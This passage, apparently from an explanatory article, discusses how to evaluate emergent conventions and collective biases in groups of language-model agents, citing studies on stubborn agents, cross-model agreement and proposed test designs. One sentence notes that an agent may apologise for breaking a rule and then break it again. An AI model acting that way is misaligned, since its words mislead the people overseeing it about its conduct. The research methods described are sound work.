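De Marzo and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of positions per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. For most groups, the theory correctly predicted whether they would stay on that side or return to the favoured one. It also predicted fairly well how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group. The agents were given no reason to agree, so these were opinions rather than conventions, but the method would work for both.

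Both successes depended on the researchers knowing exactly what each agent would see, which options it had and how it would meet others. Just increasing the number of names from two to ten makes the first method impractical, because each interaction then has 100 possible outcomes and the number of memory states rises from 1,365 to more than ten billion. Agents that write freely have no fixed list of options, so researchers would have to decide in advance which histories to sample. An unanticipated convention might well arise from a history they left out.

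Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of their agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 2.0 Flash in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94.2%. This is good evidence that the models follow similar rules, but groups of each model might still favour different letters. A collective bias can grow from differences of a few percentage points in how a model responds to particular histories, and a sample of 240 is too small to measure those differences.

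### What a better evaluation would vary

A sensible evaluation could start by giving one model a range of invented histories, including mirror-image pairs such as those in the table for "Q" and "M". This takes little compute and would reveal some biases that don't appear in the model's first choices. When there are few options, researchers could then simulate groups of many sizes and run live agents only near the sizes at which the outcome seems to change.

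Each condition needs many runs. A convention that wins in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of never winning in ten runs (0.95¹⁰), and about a 5% chance of never winning in 60. Starting some runs with the convention that usually loses would show whether it could survive. Adding a few agents that never adapt, at hubs and at the edges of the network, would show how easily the group could change.

Researchers should also vary how much agents remember, whether they share files, who can contact whom, and which models or people take part. Replacing some agents midway would show whether newcomers can learn the group's code. Anagnou and Salge suggest addressing the criticism about stated payoffs by comparing games that award points with matched versions that give only ordinary instructions. They also recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking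 a rule and then break it again.

Testing every combination would soon be impractical. Six group sizes, three memory lengths, four networks and five mixtures of models make 360 conditions, or 21,600 runs at 60 runs each. Testers would usually do better to copy the planned system as closely as possible and change one feature at a time. For a system already in use, Anagnou and Salge propose restoring a past state from its logs and running it again with some of the channels between agents cut. If a habit of the agents disappears in the replay, it probably depended on those channels.
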